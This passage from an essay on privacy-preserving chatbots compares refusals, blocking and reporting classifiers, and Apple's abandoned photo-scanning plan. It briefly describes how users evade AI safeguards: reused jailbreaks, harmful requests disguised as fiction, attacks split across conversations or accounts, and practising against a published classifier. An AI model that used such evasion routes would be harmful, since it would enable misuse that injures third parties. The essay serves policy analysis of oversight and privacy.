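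**Training the model to refuse** gives some protection without giving the operator any information about users' conversations. The makers of most open-weight models already do this, so a service like Confer probably gets some refusals without adding any safety software. The operator can test the refusals on invented users before release, but it won't learn about the failures that real users discover. Someone who finds a trick that works can keep using it until a researcher or another user reports it. Meta lets people report messages, but someone who has just obtained instructions for a weapon is unlikely to report them.

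**A sealed classifier that only blocks** can catch what the model fails to refuse. Christakis and Swire say Incognito Chat works this way, with both the prompt and the classifier's result staying inside the seal. But their list of Meta's classifiers comes from an older company post about Llama 3, and it includes CyberSec Eval 2, which is a set of tests rather than a live filter. Incognito Chat may therefore use different tools.

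Blocking would stop much of the misuse that can be detected from a single message. If the woman with the lump is wrongly blocked, she doesn't get an answer, but no stranger reads about her health. Christakis and Swire say such a system would still miss things like new jailbreaks, harmful requests disguised as fiction, and conversations that build up to a harmful request. They add that classifiers miss these things on ordinary services too. But an operator that can't read conversations mostly can't investigate afterwards and improve its classifier, as the operator of an ordinary service can.

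It is also difficult to stop users who repeatedly try to get around the safeguards. Meta's chatbot temporarily blocks such users, and Christakis and Swire say this can work inside the seal. But if the sealed software keeps no data after a conversation ends, the user can start a new one and try again. The operator could limit how many conversations each account starts in a day, which would slow an attacker down without revealing what anyone wrote.

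A more ambitious version would let the sealed software keep an encrypted record for each account. It could then detect that someone had asked for the parts of an attack over several weeks, and refuse to continue. This would catch some of the projects split into separate requests that most worry defenders of monitoring, though not people who spread the work across 16 accounts. But the service would be storing users' past conversations, or at least scores based on them. A future version of the software could use those records for another purpose, and a court might order the company to write such a version.

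The operator can learn something about misuse without learning who is responsible. Meta's *How We're Building Scam Alert* (August 2026) described a WhatsApp feature that checks messages for signs of a scam entirely on the user's phone and warns the user. Meta receives only anonymous totals of how many warnings people saw and what they did next, with random noise added so that nobody can work out one person's contribution. The operator of a sealed chatbot could use similar totals to learn that blocked questions about explosives had doubled in a week, much as Anthropic uses Clio to study broad patterns. It could then test its safeguards harder, but it couldn't stop the person behind the increase.

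**A sealed classifier that reports** is the only one of the four that could bring in a human reviewer or the police without the user's help. It could have flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, and OpenAI's staff would have faced the same decision about whether to call the police. The report could contain the conversation or only a category and a severity score, as in the system OpenAI previewed for business customers. A score reveals less, but it is a poor basis for calling the police because nobody can check whether the software mistook a short story for a real threat.

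### What the operator no longer knows

A company that can't read conversations also faces much less legal liability. Several lawsuits against chatbot companies, including those over Tumbler Ridge, depend on what the company knew or should have known. Christakis and Swire point out that careful monitoring gives future plaintiffs more evidence, which creates a perverse incentive for companies to monitor less carefully. Making conversations unreadable to the company is the most extreme response to that incentive. Plaintiffs could still argue that the company designed its refusals or classifiers badly, so it would have to defend the choices it made before release.

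Reports of child sexual abuse material could fall sharply, because the law requires a company to report such material only after becoming aware of it, and a company that cannot read conversations rarely will. Incognito Chat avoided much of this problem at launch by not accepting images. If Meta adds image support, as Cathcart said it intends to, it will have to choose between silently blocking abuse images and reporting the people who upload them.

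Police would still have other sources of evidence. They could search a suspect's phone, and Christakis and Swire mention location records, device data and ordinary cloud backups. These sources help most when police already have a suspect. They are much less useful for discovering that someone nobody suspects is planning an attack, and the chance of discovering this is the strongest reason to want reporting.

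### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to combine privacy with reporting. iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a short code that stayed the same if the photo was resized or slightly edited, then compare that code with codes from child-safety organisations. Apple would learn nothing about an account until the account had around 30 matches. Its staff would then look at reduced copies of the matching photos and report any real abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

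Apple planned to enforce this threshold with a mathematical method called secret sharing. Each matching photo would carry one share of a key, and Apple would need 30 shares to work out the key and open the copies. If the threshold were two, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share could be a different point on that line. Someone with one point would learn nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. Two points would determine the line and reveal the key. A threshold of 30 requires a more complicated curve, which takes 30 points to determine.

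Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching program from Apple's software and made unrelated pictures that produced the same code. Apple replied that a separate check on its servers would catch such false matches.

The more important objections were about what the system could become. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2021) argued that scanning on people's devices amounts to bulk surveillance, because it searches everyone's private data without prior suspicion. The 14 authors, who included some of the inventors of modern cryptography, warned that a government could demand additions to the list of forbidden material, and that users would have no good way to tell what their phones were scanning for. Criminals could also study the software on their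 own phones and learn to evade it.

Most of this applies to a sealed chatbot that reports its users. It would search everybody's conversations to find a few suspects, and its operator could make it report conversations about protest or abortion by changing the classifier. The paper's objection to searching the user's own device is less relevant, because a chatbot user has already chosen to send her question to a server.

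A chatbot classifier would also be less accurate than Apple's system, because it would have to judge what new sentences mean, whereas Apple was looking for copies of known images. A threshold of 30 flags prevents false alarms only if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. Someone who sends 1,000 ordinary messages a year will have about one false flag, and will almost never reach 30 by chance. But a crime novelist could reach 30 in a week, because the classifier would keep misreading her work. A high threshold would also miss someone who asked only one question, however dangerous it was.

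Defenders of Apple's plan replied that it would reveal less than the usual practice, in which a company can open every photo on its servers. Apple said it would refuse government demands to look for anything else, and would use only codes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. Two senior technical specialists at British intelligence and cybersecurity agencies argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) that companies could do this kind of scanning safely in many situations.

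Defenders of a reporting chatbot can also point out that attestation and a public log would make secret expansion harder, because outsiders would see that the operator had changed its software. But outsiders would also need to know what the change did, and a company that publishes its whole classifier helps attackers practise against it. The company could let independent auditors examine the classifier in private, but users would then have to trust the auditors. These checks also address only secret changes, and a government could order a new category openly.

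Apple paused its plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, it told a child-safety group that scanning for one kind of content would open the way to bulk surveillance, which was close to what its critics had said in 2021.

Whether a sealed service with a reporting classifier improves privacy depends on the service it replaces. It would give ChatGPT's users much more privacy, since OpenAI could no longer read, train on or hand over conversations that stayed below the threshold, but Confer's users would lose the assurance that nobody is looking through their chats for suspects. Under Clarke's definition, the sealed service would still conduct mass surveillance, although its staff would read far fewer conversations than they could on an ordinary one.
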